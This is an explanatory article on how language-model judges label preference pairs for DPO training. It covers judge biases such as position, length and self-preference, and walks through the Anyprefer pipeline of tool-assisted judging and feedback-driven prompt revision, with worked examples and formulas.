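# Tool-assisted AI judges and feedback-driven prompt revision in the making of preference data

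## Preference data and the errors of AI judges

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a query and two responses to it, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. After a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on these pairs to shift it towards the kind of answer that people rate more highly. At first people compared the responses, but this is slow and expensive, so in many projects a second language model, called the judge, now ranks them.

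A model trained on an AI judge's preferences also learns the judge's mistakes. Researchers have tried two remedies. One gives the judge external tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an image-analysis model, so that it doesn't rely only on what it learned in training. The other uses feedback on the preference pairs to rewrite the prompts of both the judge and the generator, the model that writes the responses. How much either remedy can help depends on which mistakes judges make and how those mistakes affect the trained model.

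### From a query to an update

Take the query "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and when?" The generator answers several times. It draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so the attempts differ. Suppose it writes these four:

- "Marie Curie, in 1903."
- "Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel."
- A long paragraph on Curie's life that dates her first prize to 1911, the year of her second.
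- "Irène Joliot-Curie, in 1935."

The judge scores the four responses 4, 5, 3 and 1 out of 5. A common recipe is to keep the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the preference pair and discard the other two.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model on them, a model that gives any response a score, and then to train the generator by reinforcement learning to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the generator directly. It computes a quantity $r(y)$ for each response $y$ and makes the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ small:

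$$r(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one. The loss is an average over all $N$ pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before this training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the generator to the frozen copy.

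The quantity $r(y)$ is an implicit reward, which is positive if the response has become more probable since training began. The loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards.

At the start, the generator and its copy are identical, so both rewards are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as probable as before and the dispreferred one a tenth as probable, the difference between the rewards becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, $\sigma(0.46)$ is 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49.

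The formula contains no facts about Marie Curie, so if the judge had ranked the 1911 paragraph first, the same arithmetic would have made 1911 more probable. Rafailov and colleagues also show that a pair has a larger effect on the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, when the implicit rewards contradict the pair's label. So once the generator has learned from other pairs to rank two responses correctly, a wrong label on them affects the gradient more than a right one would.

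### One model as writer and judge

The cheapest option is to use the generator as its own judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) does this with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model samples four responses to each new query, then scores each response three times from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, and the three scores are averaged. The best and worst responses form a pair, which is dropped if their scores tie. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

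The loop improved the model, at least by GPT-4's grading. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Their rubric, borrowed from earlier work, included an instruction to use web search, which the model could not do.

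An error could reinforce itself here. Suppose the model's weights make 1911 the most likely answer for the date of Curie's first prize, and only one sample in four gives the correct date, 1903. The same weights are used to score the samples, so the scores will also tend to favour 1911, and DPO then makes 1911 more probable. If the share of correct samples drops from 25% to 10%, the chance that a batch of four contains a correct response for the judge to choose drops from 68% to 34%.

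*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the extreme case of self-judging, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. A response with probability 0.6 then outranks one with probability 0.3 whether or not it is true, and each round widens the gap. In practice, a model can sometimes spot a mistake in its own finished answer, and the early gains of Yuan and colleagues would be hard to explain otherwise. Still, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, give the amplification of inherent biases as their reason for using a separate judge with tools. A separate judge alone only partly solves the problem, since two models that learned from similar text may well share the same errors, such as a wrong date.

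### Four ways for a judge to go wrong

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement errors from judgement biases, which much of the literature conflates. A judge makes an error when it misestimates quality because it lacks knowledge or reasoning skill. It shows a bias when something irrelevant to quality shifts its verdict while quality stays fixed. A search engine can supply a missing date, but it is much less clear that it can correct a preference for long answers.

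A judge has position bias when its verdict depends on the order of the candidates. For example, it picks "1903" over "1911" when 1903 comes first, but picks "1911" when 1911 comes first. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) showed four small open judges 534 pairs in both orders. The pairs came from JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels are based on objective correctness. Between 32% and 50% of the verdicts flipped when the order changed. On the pairs that flipped, the first verdict matched the reference label about half the time, which is roughly chance level, compared with 60–69% of the time on the other pairs.

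Larger judges seem less biased towards one slot, though this depends on how bias is measured. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from spring 2026, and measured how far the share of wins for one slot deviated from 0.5. The deviation ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. But this is a net figure, so a judge that flips towards the first slot on a fifth of pairs and towards the second on another fifth would score zero. Strong models also still flip on hard material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset of long outputs.

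Length bias is a preference for the longer response regardless of its quality, as when a judge prefers the rambling 1911 paragraph to the bare "Marie Curie, in 1903." *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it by padding answers to nearly three times their length, so that a fair judge would call a tie. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was near zero and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version, at −0.12.

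Norman and colleagues appear to disagree, since they found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But they used ordinary pairs, in which length and quality vary together. Soumik's padded pairs isolate length better, though there are only 50 of them and the judges tested on them date from 2024 and 2025. Whether length affects the verdicts of newer models is still an open question.

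Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses or ones that resemble them. Given two equally good accounts of Curie's prize, for example, the judge picks the one written in its own manner. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, where the largest possible gap was seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer barely changed the effect, so they were probably responding to style or to shared ideas of a good answer.

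That design rules out the explanation that some models write better answers. However, a model that got a hard question wrong is also likely to miss the mistake when it judges its own answer, even without favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a baseline that compares how often a judge backs its own wrong answer with how often it backs a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which tested ten judges, reports that apparent self-preference disappears once controls are applied. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physicians' review either, so nobody can yet tell whether the judge or the outside panel was more accurate on a given answer. The dispute matters less for the self-rewarding loop, because favouritism and a failure to spot its own mistakes both push the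 generator further towards what it already does.

The remaining failure is lack of knowledge. A judge that does not know when Curie won a Nobel Prize, for example, falls back on how well the answer reads. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took pairs of long factual responses and planted errors in one response from each pair. Asked simply to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose the response without planted errors 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A longer prompt, which among other things made the judge write its own answer first, raised the figure to 78%.

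GPT-4o is now an old model. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that it judged 67% of pairs correctly and Llama 3.3 70B 66%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 96%. The gap in knowledge has narrowed a great deal for the strongest models on questions of that kind, but it remains wide for the cheaper judges that a project might want for labelling tens of thousands of pairs.

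### Random and systematic label error

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences. Random error makes a measurement unreliable, so the result changes when the measurement is repeated. Systematic error makes it invalid, and repetition gives the same wrong result. The two kinds of error affect a generator very differently.

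Start with random error. Let $p$ be the probability that careful experts would prefer response 1 to response 2, and let the judge's label flip with probability $e$, whatever the responses contain. A label in favour of response 1 can come about in two ways. Either the experts would prefer it and the label does not flip, with probability $p(1-e)$, or they would not and it does, with probability $(1-p)e$. Together these give

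$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and a fifth of labels flip (so $e$ = 0.2), the preference rate for response 1 in the data is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Its distance from a coin toss shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap that DPO tries to fit falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Response 1 stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 0.5, but one needs roughly three times as many pairs to tell the preference from a coin toss with the same confidence.

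Suppose instead that the judge makes a systematic error of similar size. Take 1,000 pairs in which one response is longer, and assume the longer one is better in 500 of them. The judge labels those 500 correctly. In the other 500 it wrongly prefers the longer response 30% of the time, which makes 150 wrong labels. It is right on 85% of pairs overall, yet the longer response wins 650 times out of 1,000, even though length is unrelated to quality in these data. DPO trained on these labels would favor longer responses by a reward gap of about 0.62. If the 150 errors had been random, the longer response would have won about 500 times, and the generator would not have learned to prefer either length.

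More pairs do not help here, because they only make the 65% more precise and the generator learns it more firmly. A bias is also easier to learn than a fact, since length is a factor in nearly every pair, while a fact about Marie Curie appears in only a handful. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, and such models learn from the same sort of pairs.

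Whether a judge's error is random or systematic can depend on the pipeline. If the pipeline shuffles the order of the two responses, position bias is unrelated to their content and acts much like random flips. But it favours the newer model if that model's response always comes first. Even with shuffling, the errors do not match the formula exactly, because $e$ is not constant. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that people had already ranked, found position bias mostly on pairs close in quality. A wrong label does the least harm on such pairs.

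Asking the same judge repeatedly and averaging its scores, as Yuan and colleagues did with three scores, averages out random error but does not remove bias. A consistent judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but still had a position bias above 0.10.

### Agreement and the value of a pair

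The usual score for a judge is agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the response that a reference label prefers. The label may come from people, or from the way the pair was built, as with the planted errors of Findeis and colleagues. Guessing gives about 50%, so 75% is only halfway between a coin and perfection. Some authors therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, from the observed agreement, $p_o$:

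$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human labels, Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of only 0.51. Ties probably explain part of this larger gap, because the human labels include them but the agreement figure excludes them.

Neither number measures how useful a pair is for training. The judge with the length bias and the judge with random flips both agreed with the truth on 85% of pairs, but only the length-biased judge's labels trained the generator to ramble. The two judges differ on a measure used in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which is accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. The difference is 30 points (100% − 70%) for the length-biased judge and zero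 for the judge with random flips.

A correct label can also be of little use for training. If two responses wrongly date Curie's prize to 1911 and 1935, the judge may rightly prefer the one that at least names the right woman, but DPO will then raise the probability of a false date. If the generator already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair has little weight in the gradient. The human labels used as a reference can also be wrong. When human annotators expressed a preference in the dataset with planted errors, they chose the clean response only 77% of the time, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would make the same mistakes.

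There is some direct evidence that a more accurate reward model can be less useful for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained a small language model with different reward models and used a separate reward model as a proxy for the true reward. Training with a reward model with an accuracy of 0.850 raised the true reward on test queries by 0.198, while training with one with an accuracy of 0.828 raised it by 0.251. The experiment used policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning in which the generator keeps producing new responses for scoring. DPO on a fixed set of pairs might behave differently.

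## A complete procedure that joins tools, judge and prompt revision

Anyprefer combines tool-assisted judging and prompt revision in one pipeline. Zhou and colleagues presented an early version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and the full version at ICLR in 2025. It follows the self-rewarding loop up to the choice of the best and worst responses, except that it uses a separate judge with external tools. A model then rates the finished pair. If the rating is too low, Anyprefer revises the prompts of both the generator and the judge and starts again on the same query. The resulting dataset, Anyprefer-V1, contains 58,000 pairs for text, natural images, medical images and robot control.

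### From five responses to one pair

Zhou and colleagues' procedure, Algorithm 1, handles one query at a time. The generator first writes five responses to a prompt $p_t$, which is initially the query itself. More samples would give the judge more variety but require more computation. Even with five, producing 58,000 pairs takes at least 290,000 responses.

The judge then selects tools from the set available for the task. It might run a web search for a question about a date, or an object detector for a question about a photograph. In the formal description, each tool receives only the query. This can't be true of every tool, because one of the text tools is a reward model, which needs a response to score. Algorithm 1 is more consistent with that requirement, since it has the judge gather knowledge for each candidate response.

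The tools return different kinds of material, such as search results, object labels and box coordinates, so the judge merges it before scoring. In their published prompt for this step, Zhou and colleagues instruct the judge to work out which information it needs, which is redundant and which is wrong, and then to write only a consolidated version. The prompt also contains the responses and refers to the score from the previous round, so the judge can merge the same search results differently on a second attempt.

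The check for errors can help the judge drop a wrong year found on a web page. But the judge decides what counts as an error partly from what it learned in training. If it learned the wrong year, it can also drop a correct one that the tools return, even though the tools are there to correct such mistakes.

Next, the judge rates each response with an integer from 1 (worst) to 10 (perfect). The published judging prompt gives it the role of an expert in the task's field and requires it to analyse all the answers before scoring them. The criteria are helpfulness, meaning that the response answers the question, and correctness, meaning that the information is accurate "according to the context". If the context holds the merged tool results, as it presumably does, and those results include a wrong year, a judge that follows its instructions will mark down a response that gives the right one.

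All five responses go into one prompt, so their order might affect the scores, as it did for the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested on pairs. Algorithm 1 doesn't shuffle the responses. It also has no rule for ties, which must be fairly common with five responses and only ten possible scores. A tie at the top does little harm, since either response will do, but a five-way tie would leave no real preference to learn from.

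The highest- and lowest-scoring responses then form the pair, as in the common recipe.

### Scoring the pair

Yuan and colleagues used their pairs directly for DPO. Zhou and colleagues first assess whether each pair is worth training on. Training the generator on every pair separately and measuring the result would be impractical, so a language model reads the query and both responses and gives the pair a score, $R$, from 1 to 10. Zhou and colleagues call this model the reward model, but "pair scorer" is clearer because a reward model usually scores single responses.

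The pair-scoring prompt sets two criteria. The preferred response should be coherent and as correct as possible. The dispreferred response should be worse in some particular way, but it should stay on topic and not differ in too many respects. In the prompt's example, the preferred response is "The capital of France is Paris", and a good counterpart is "The capital of France is London". "France is a country in Europe" is a bad counterpart because it changes the subject, and a scrambled sentence about London is bad because both the fact and the grammar are wrong.

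The conference poster by Zhou and colleagues includes an example of the kind of pair they wanted. The question is which fruits are in the top right compartment of a lunchbox. One response names pineapple and oranges, and the other names kiwis and a grapefruit. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so DPO can learn only from the fruit, and a bias towards long or fluent answers can't favour either response.

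The second criterion conflicts somewhat with the way the pair is chosen. The pair consists of the best and worst of five responses, which have the largest gap in score and often differ in several ways at once, but the pair scorer is supposed to reward a narrow contrast. A judge can therefore rank all five responses perfectly and still produce a pair that fails.

According to the poster, the feedback is meant to make the data more diverse and more difficult. The narrow-contrast criterion plausibly makes pairs harder, but it is more doubtful that the feedback increases diversity. Zhou and colleagues write that $R$ reflects diversity, yet the published prompt has no criterion for it, and a model that rates one pair at a time cannot tell whether the dataset already has fifty pairs about capital cities.

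If $R$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the pair goes into the dataset. Otherwise, Anyprefer revises the prompts and repeats the procedure, starting by sampling five new responses.

### The objective and the "game"

Zhou and colleagues state the goal as a choice of two prompts, $p_t$ for the generator and $p_j$ for the judge. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, as in the DPO loss, the objective is

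$$\max_{p_t,\;p_j}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y_w, y_l)\ \big|\ \pi_t(\cdot \mid p_t),\ \pi_j(\cdot \mid p_j),\ x,\ \{q_i\}\bigr].$$

$\pi_t$ is the generator, $\pi_j$ is the judge, $x$ is the query and the $q_i$ are the outputs of the tools. Everything to the right of the bar describes the set-up that produces the pair. The same set-up can produce a different pair each time, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over all the pairs it might produce. Suppose the current prompts lead to a pair scored 8 half the time and a pair scored 4 the other half, so the expected score is 6. A new wording that leads to the higher-scoring pair three times in four raises the expected score to 7, which makes it the better prompt by this standard.

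The procedure changes only the prompts and keeps the weights of both models fixed. The objective reflects truth only to the extent that the pair scorer detects it.

Zhou and colleagues describe this set-up as a cooperative two-player Markov game, a term from research on several agents that learn together. *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines a Markov game by its players, its states, the actions available to each player, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and the players' actions, a reward for each player, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The game is fully cooperative if all players always receive the same reward.

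The generator and the judge cooperate. The generator first writes responses, the judge then ranks them, and both receive $R$. In an adversarial set-up, the judge would instead earn reward by catching the generator's mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues specify the players, what each one produces and the shared reward, but they define no states and no rule for moving between them, so the formulation is less complete than its name suggests. One could take the query, the two prompts and the last score as the state, and the revision of the prompts as the move to the next state. The omission matters little in practice. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that when all agents share one reward and act as a single coordinated decision maker, ordinary single-agent methods apply. One can therefore think of Anyprefer's $p_t$ and $p_j$ as two halves of one long prompt to be improved.

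The shared reward makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Suppose a pair scores 3 because the preferred response is false. If all five responses were false, the generator's prompt needs work. If one was true and the judge ranked it third, the fault is in the judge's prompt or the tool results. The score is 3 in both cases. Algorithm 1 updates both prompts every time without checking which case applies, though Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of revising only one.

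### An update rule that is an analogy

For the revision itself, Zhou and colleagues print this rule:

$$p_t \leftarrow p_t + \eta\,\nabla_{p_t}\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y_w, y_l)\bigr], \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j + \eta\,\nabla_{p_j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y_w, y_l)\bigr].$$

This is the form of gradient ascent, the standard way to increase a quantity that depends on numbers, such as a network's weights. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. But $p_t$ and $p_j$ are pieces of text. A derivative measures the effect of an arbitrarily small change, and text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. One can replace "brief" with "short", but one cannot make 1% of that change. Adding a multiple of a gradient to a sentence is also meaningless.

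The rule is therefore an analogy, and Zhou and colleagues say only that the process is "similar to" gradient descent. They cite two earlier methods as their motivation. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), Pryzant, Iter and colleagues replaced the derivative with a language model's written criticism of a prompt, and the gradient step with a language model's edit of that prompt. *TextGrad* (2024) also uses the notation of derivatives for written feedback and calls it an analogy.

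The analogy is loose. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that the step size $\eta$ is undefined when the parameter is a prompt, and Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how much to change. Anyprefer's rule also averages over many possible pairs, while Algorithm 1 revises the prompts after a single failed pair.

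In practice, a language model probably receives the two prompts along with some feedback and writes new versions. Appendix D of the paper includes the prompts for judging, merging tool knowledge and scoring the pair, but no prompt for rewriting $p_t$ or $p_j$, so the details are unclear. They matter because a rewriter can do little with a bare "4/10" but could do much more with the analysis that the pair scorer has to write before giving its score. Zhou and colleagues describe the feedback only as the reward $R$.

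The paper also gives no value for the threshold $\tau$ and no limit on the number of rounds. Anyone rebuilding Anyprefer has to choose both, and these choices affect the data. With a threshold of 5, the procedure might almost never revise a prompt, while with 9 it might revise prompts for most queries.

Without a limit, a pair can also pass by chance. Each round draws five new responses, so the second or third attempt can succeed even if the new prompts are no better than the old ones. If the original prompts yield a passing pair 40% of the time, three independent attempts without revision would yield at least one passing pair 78% of the time. Showing that revision helps would require comparing it with resampling from the original prompts.

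The pair scorer's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the generator cannot answer a query correctly and the scorer wrongly passes one bad pair in ten, the chance that a bad pair gets through within five attempts is 41%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Algorithm 1 as printed repeats until a pair passes, so on the hardest queries a scoring mistake may well end the loop. Dropping a query after a fixed number of rounds would reduce this risk but leave fewer hard queries in the dataset.

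### One query through two rounds

The following example is an illustration. The responses, scores, revised prompts and threshold of 7 are all invented.

The query is "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win, and in which fields?" The judge runs a web search, which returns her prizes in physics (1903) and chemistry (1911), along with a passage about her daughter's prize in 1935. The judge drops the passage about the daughter as redundant when it merges the results, then scores the five responses in the left half of the table.

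| First round | Score | Second round | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two: physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." | 10 | "Two: physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911." | 10 |
| "Two, in physics and chemistry." | 9 | "Two, in physics and chemistry." | 9 |
| "Two, both in physics." | 4 | "She won two, one in physics and one in chemistry." | 9 |
| "One, in physics." | 3 | "One, in physics." | 4 |
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and studied in Paris." | 1 | "Two: physics in 1903 and medicine in 1911." | 3 |

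The first pair consists of the response with both dates and the sentence about Warsaw and Paris. The judge has ranked all the responses sensibly, but the dispreferred one doesn't address the question. The pair scorer gives the pair 4 out of 10, which is below the threshold.

Anyprefer now revises both prompts. It adds "State the number of prizes and the field of each" to the query to form the generator's prompt, and it adds "Naming a wrong field is a worse mistake than leaving one out" to the judge's prompt. The generator writes five new responses, and this time they all address the question. The judge ranks the response that names medicine last, whereas without the added sentence it might have ranked "One, in physics" last. The two responses in the new pair differ in a single word, "chemistry" against "medicine". The pair scorer gives the pair a 9, and it enters the dataset.

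A repair was possible without new samples or a revision. The first five responses already included "Two, both in physics", which would have made a reasonable pair with the best response, and one more call to the pair scorer could have confirmed this. But Algorithm 1 always pairs the best and worst responses, so it never tries the ones in between.

The second-round responses answer a revised prompt, which adds an instruction to the original query. If training attaches the pair to the original query, the generator learns to answer as though the extra instruction were always there. This is harmless when the instruction is to name the fields, but it could do damage if a revision suited one query and not others like it.

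Once Anyprefer has collected its pairs, it trains the generator on them with DPO and begins the next cycle, as in the self-rewarding loop. The experiments ran three cycles. Inside this outer loop, which changes the generator's weights, an inner loop rewords prompts to get a better pair.

### Models and tools in the four applications

The procedure stays much the same from one application to the next, while the models and tools change.

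| Application | Generator | Judge | External tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-4o | DuckDuckGo web search; FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model |
| Natural images | LLaVA-1.5 7B | GPT-4o | Florence-2-large (object detection); BLIP-2 (short captions); Grounded SAM (detection and outlining of objects) |
| Medical images | LLaVA-Med v1.5 | GPT-4o | MiniGPT-Med, MedVInT and CheXagent, all models for medical images |
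| Robot control | OpenVLA | A judge of robot trajectories | Grounded SAM |

The generators were small open models, and GPT-4o was far stronger than any of them. This avoids the main weakness of the self-rewarding loop, but it also means part of any improvement may come from GPT-4o's own knowledge rather than the tools.

For text, a web search can supply a fact that the judge lacks, while the reward model supplies a second estimate of quality, learned from earlier preference data. If the reward model has a length bias, as some of those that Fein and colleagues tested did, the judge receives that bias as though it were evidence.

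The procedure fits robot control least easily. A response there is a trajectory, a sequence of movements such as those a simulated arm makes to put a carrot on a plate or stack one cube on another. OpenVLA produces movements, not words, so it could not judge its own attempts, and Zhou and colleagues had to use LLaVA-1.5 7B as the judge for the self-rewarding baseline.

GPT-4o is both the judge and the pair scorer for text, and it appears to have both roles for the two kinds of images as well, so the pair score is not an independent check on the judge. Suppose the judge puts a false response first in 10% of pairs. A scorer with different knowledge might miss a fifth of these mistakes, and 2% of all pairs would then pass with a false preferred response. If the scorer is the same model and misses four fifths of them, 8% would pass. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to dispute that the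 same model would miss more mistakes, since a model that has just accepted a wrong date will often accept it again. The pair scorer's prompt has a slot for context, and tool results placed there could help if the merge has not already removed the correct date. Using a pair scorer from another developer would be a simple safeguard.

In the medical application, the preferred response is the ground truth, the reference answer that comes with each question, and the generator supplies only the dispreferred response. Zhou and colleagues used the ground truth because they found that current models for medical images could not write responses good enough to prefer. Their comparison of datasets nevertheless lists Anyprefer-V1 as requiring no human effort and names the generator as the source of its responses. Nobody had to label new pairs, but the method in this form needs existing reference answers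 for medical images.

The medical judge also no longer chooses the preferred answer, only the one the generator should move away from. It can still choose wrongly. If the response it ranks last is correct but worded differently from the reference, DPO lowers the probability of a correct answer.

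## How a judge chooses tools and combines what they return

Anyprefer lets the judge choose its tools and combines their outputs in a single prompt. Other designs specify how to do both steps or train the judge to do them. In all these designs, a tool helps only if it addresses a mistake the judge would otherwise make.

| Judge's error | Does outside evidence address it? | Tool or usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
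| Missing or outdated fact | Yes | Web search, source documents |
| Faulty arithmetic | Yes | Calculator, code execution |
| Misjudged computer program | Yes | Code execution on test cases |
| Miscounted words, overlooked format rule | Yes | A short program that counts or matches text |
| Misread image | Yes | Object detectors, captioning models |
| Position bias | No | Ask in both orders, or score each response separately |
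| Length bias | No | Statistical correction for length |
| Self-preference | No | A judge from another model family, or several judges |
| Random error | No | Repeat the judgement and average |

Findeis and colleagues point to earlier work that controls for length bias by fitting a statistical model to a judge's verdicts.

The division between "yes" and "no" is imperfect. If a search shows that the long paragraph on Marie Curie has the wrong date, even a judge with a length bias has a reason to prefer the short answer. But if both answers give 1903, the search gives no reason to prefer either, and the judge can still choose the long one because of its length.

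### Asking whether a tool would help

Findeis and colleagues use a questionnaire to choose tools. A language model reads each response separately and answers a few questions about it. The code tool has one question, whether the text might benefit from running code, and the mathematics tool has a similar one about arithmetic. The fact-checking tool has five, including whether the response could come from a wiki page, whether it solves a maths problem, and how confident the model is, from 0 to 5, that a web search would help.

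Each tool the answers call for then runs once per response. The fact-checker splits the response into individual claims, rewrites each one so it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for it, up to three times by default. The other two tools pass the response to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write and run its own tests.

Finally, a model reads the query, both responses and the tool output, and picks the better response. In the Curie example, it would see a green tick beside the claim that she won her first prize in 1903 and a red cross beside the claim that she won it in 1911. The model doesn't have to pick the response with fewer crosses. This is sensible, since a false detail can matter less than an unanswered question, but it also means the model can still favour a response because it is longer.

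If the answers rule out every tool, an ordinary judge without tools decides. If they call for a tool on only one of the two responses, the system chooses at random between judging with tools and using the ordinary judge.

The questionnaire almost always led the system to use tools on the subjects it was built for. On the datasets of programming, mathematics and long factual answers, the system fell back on the ordinary judge for between 0.2% and 2.2% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues also ran it on chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where the tools are of little help. It fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of those pairs, so it still used tools on about a quarter of them.

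These unnecessary tool calls lowered agreement on the chat and safety pairs by at most about two percentage points overall. The whole loss must come from the 26.1% of pairs where tools ran, because the rest received the ordinary judge's verdict. A two-point loss overall therefore amounts to nearly eight points on the pairs where tools ran.

To find out why, Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of these chat and safety pairs on which the system had used tools and picked the wrong response. In nine, it had used the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one instead of the one that refused. In 18 of the 30, the ordinary judge, which had no tools, was also wrong. Six of those 18 also involved the wrong tool. A poor choice of tool seems to explain only three of the other 12 errors, in which the tools apparently turned a right verdict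 into a wrong one. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often the tools corrected a wrong verdict.

Findeis and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the questionnaire, and saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets. With the longer of their two judging prompts, GPT-4o often failed to follow the required output format once it had tools, which left many pairs without a usable verdict. A newer model may well need less guidance.

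### Training the judge to call tools

A judge can also learn from examples when to use a tool. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built an early system of this kind, called Themis. It is a reward model based on Vicuna 7B, a small open language model, but it writes text before it gives a score. For each response it goes through five stages:

1. It writes a thought on whether it needs a tool.
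2. It writes the call, such as a search query or a sum.
3. It receives the tool's output.
4. It writes a rationale that draws the evidence together.
5. A final layer turns all of this into a single number.

The training loss has a term for the score and further terms for the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}}(t) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}(t)\bigr) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}.$$

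$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is the usual reward-model loss, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other one. The remaining terms measure how well the model predicts the words of each of the $T$ tool calls, of the tool's output and of the rationale. The switches $\beta$ and $\omega$ are 0 or 1. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.)

Li and colleagues trained Themis on 13,604 pairs involving seven tools, including a calendar, a translator and a search engine. GPT-4 wrote the example tool calls and rationales. On test pairs of the same kind, Themis was 93.3% accurate, compared with 75.6% for a Vicuna reward model without tools. Results for search were mixed. A version trained only on search pairs scored 76.1%, compared with 65.1% for the plain reward model, but a version trained on all the tools at once scored 64.9%, compared with 72.4% for the plain model.

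These pairs were built to need the tools, which makes the average higher than it would be on ordinary pairs. When Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their own data, it picked the right response 48.0–49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. They acknowledge that their set-up may have been at fault, and Themis's code tool takes test cases as input, which ordinary preference data do not include. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Themis learned a general skill.

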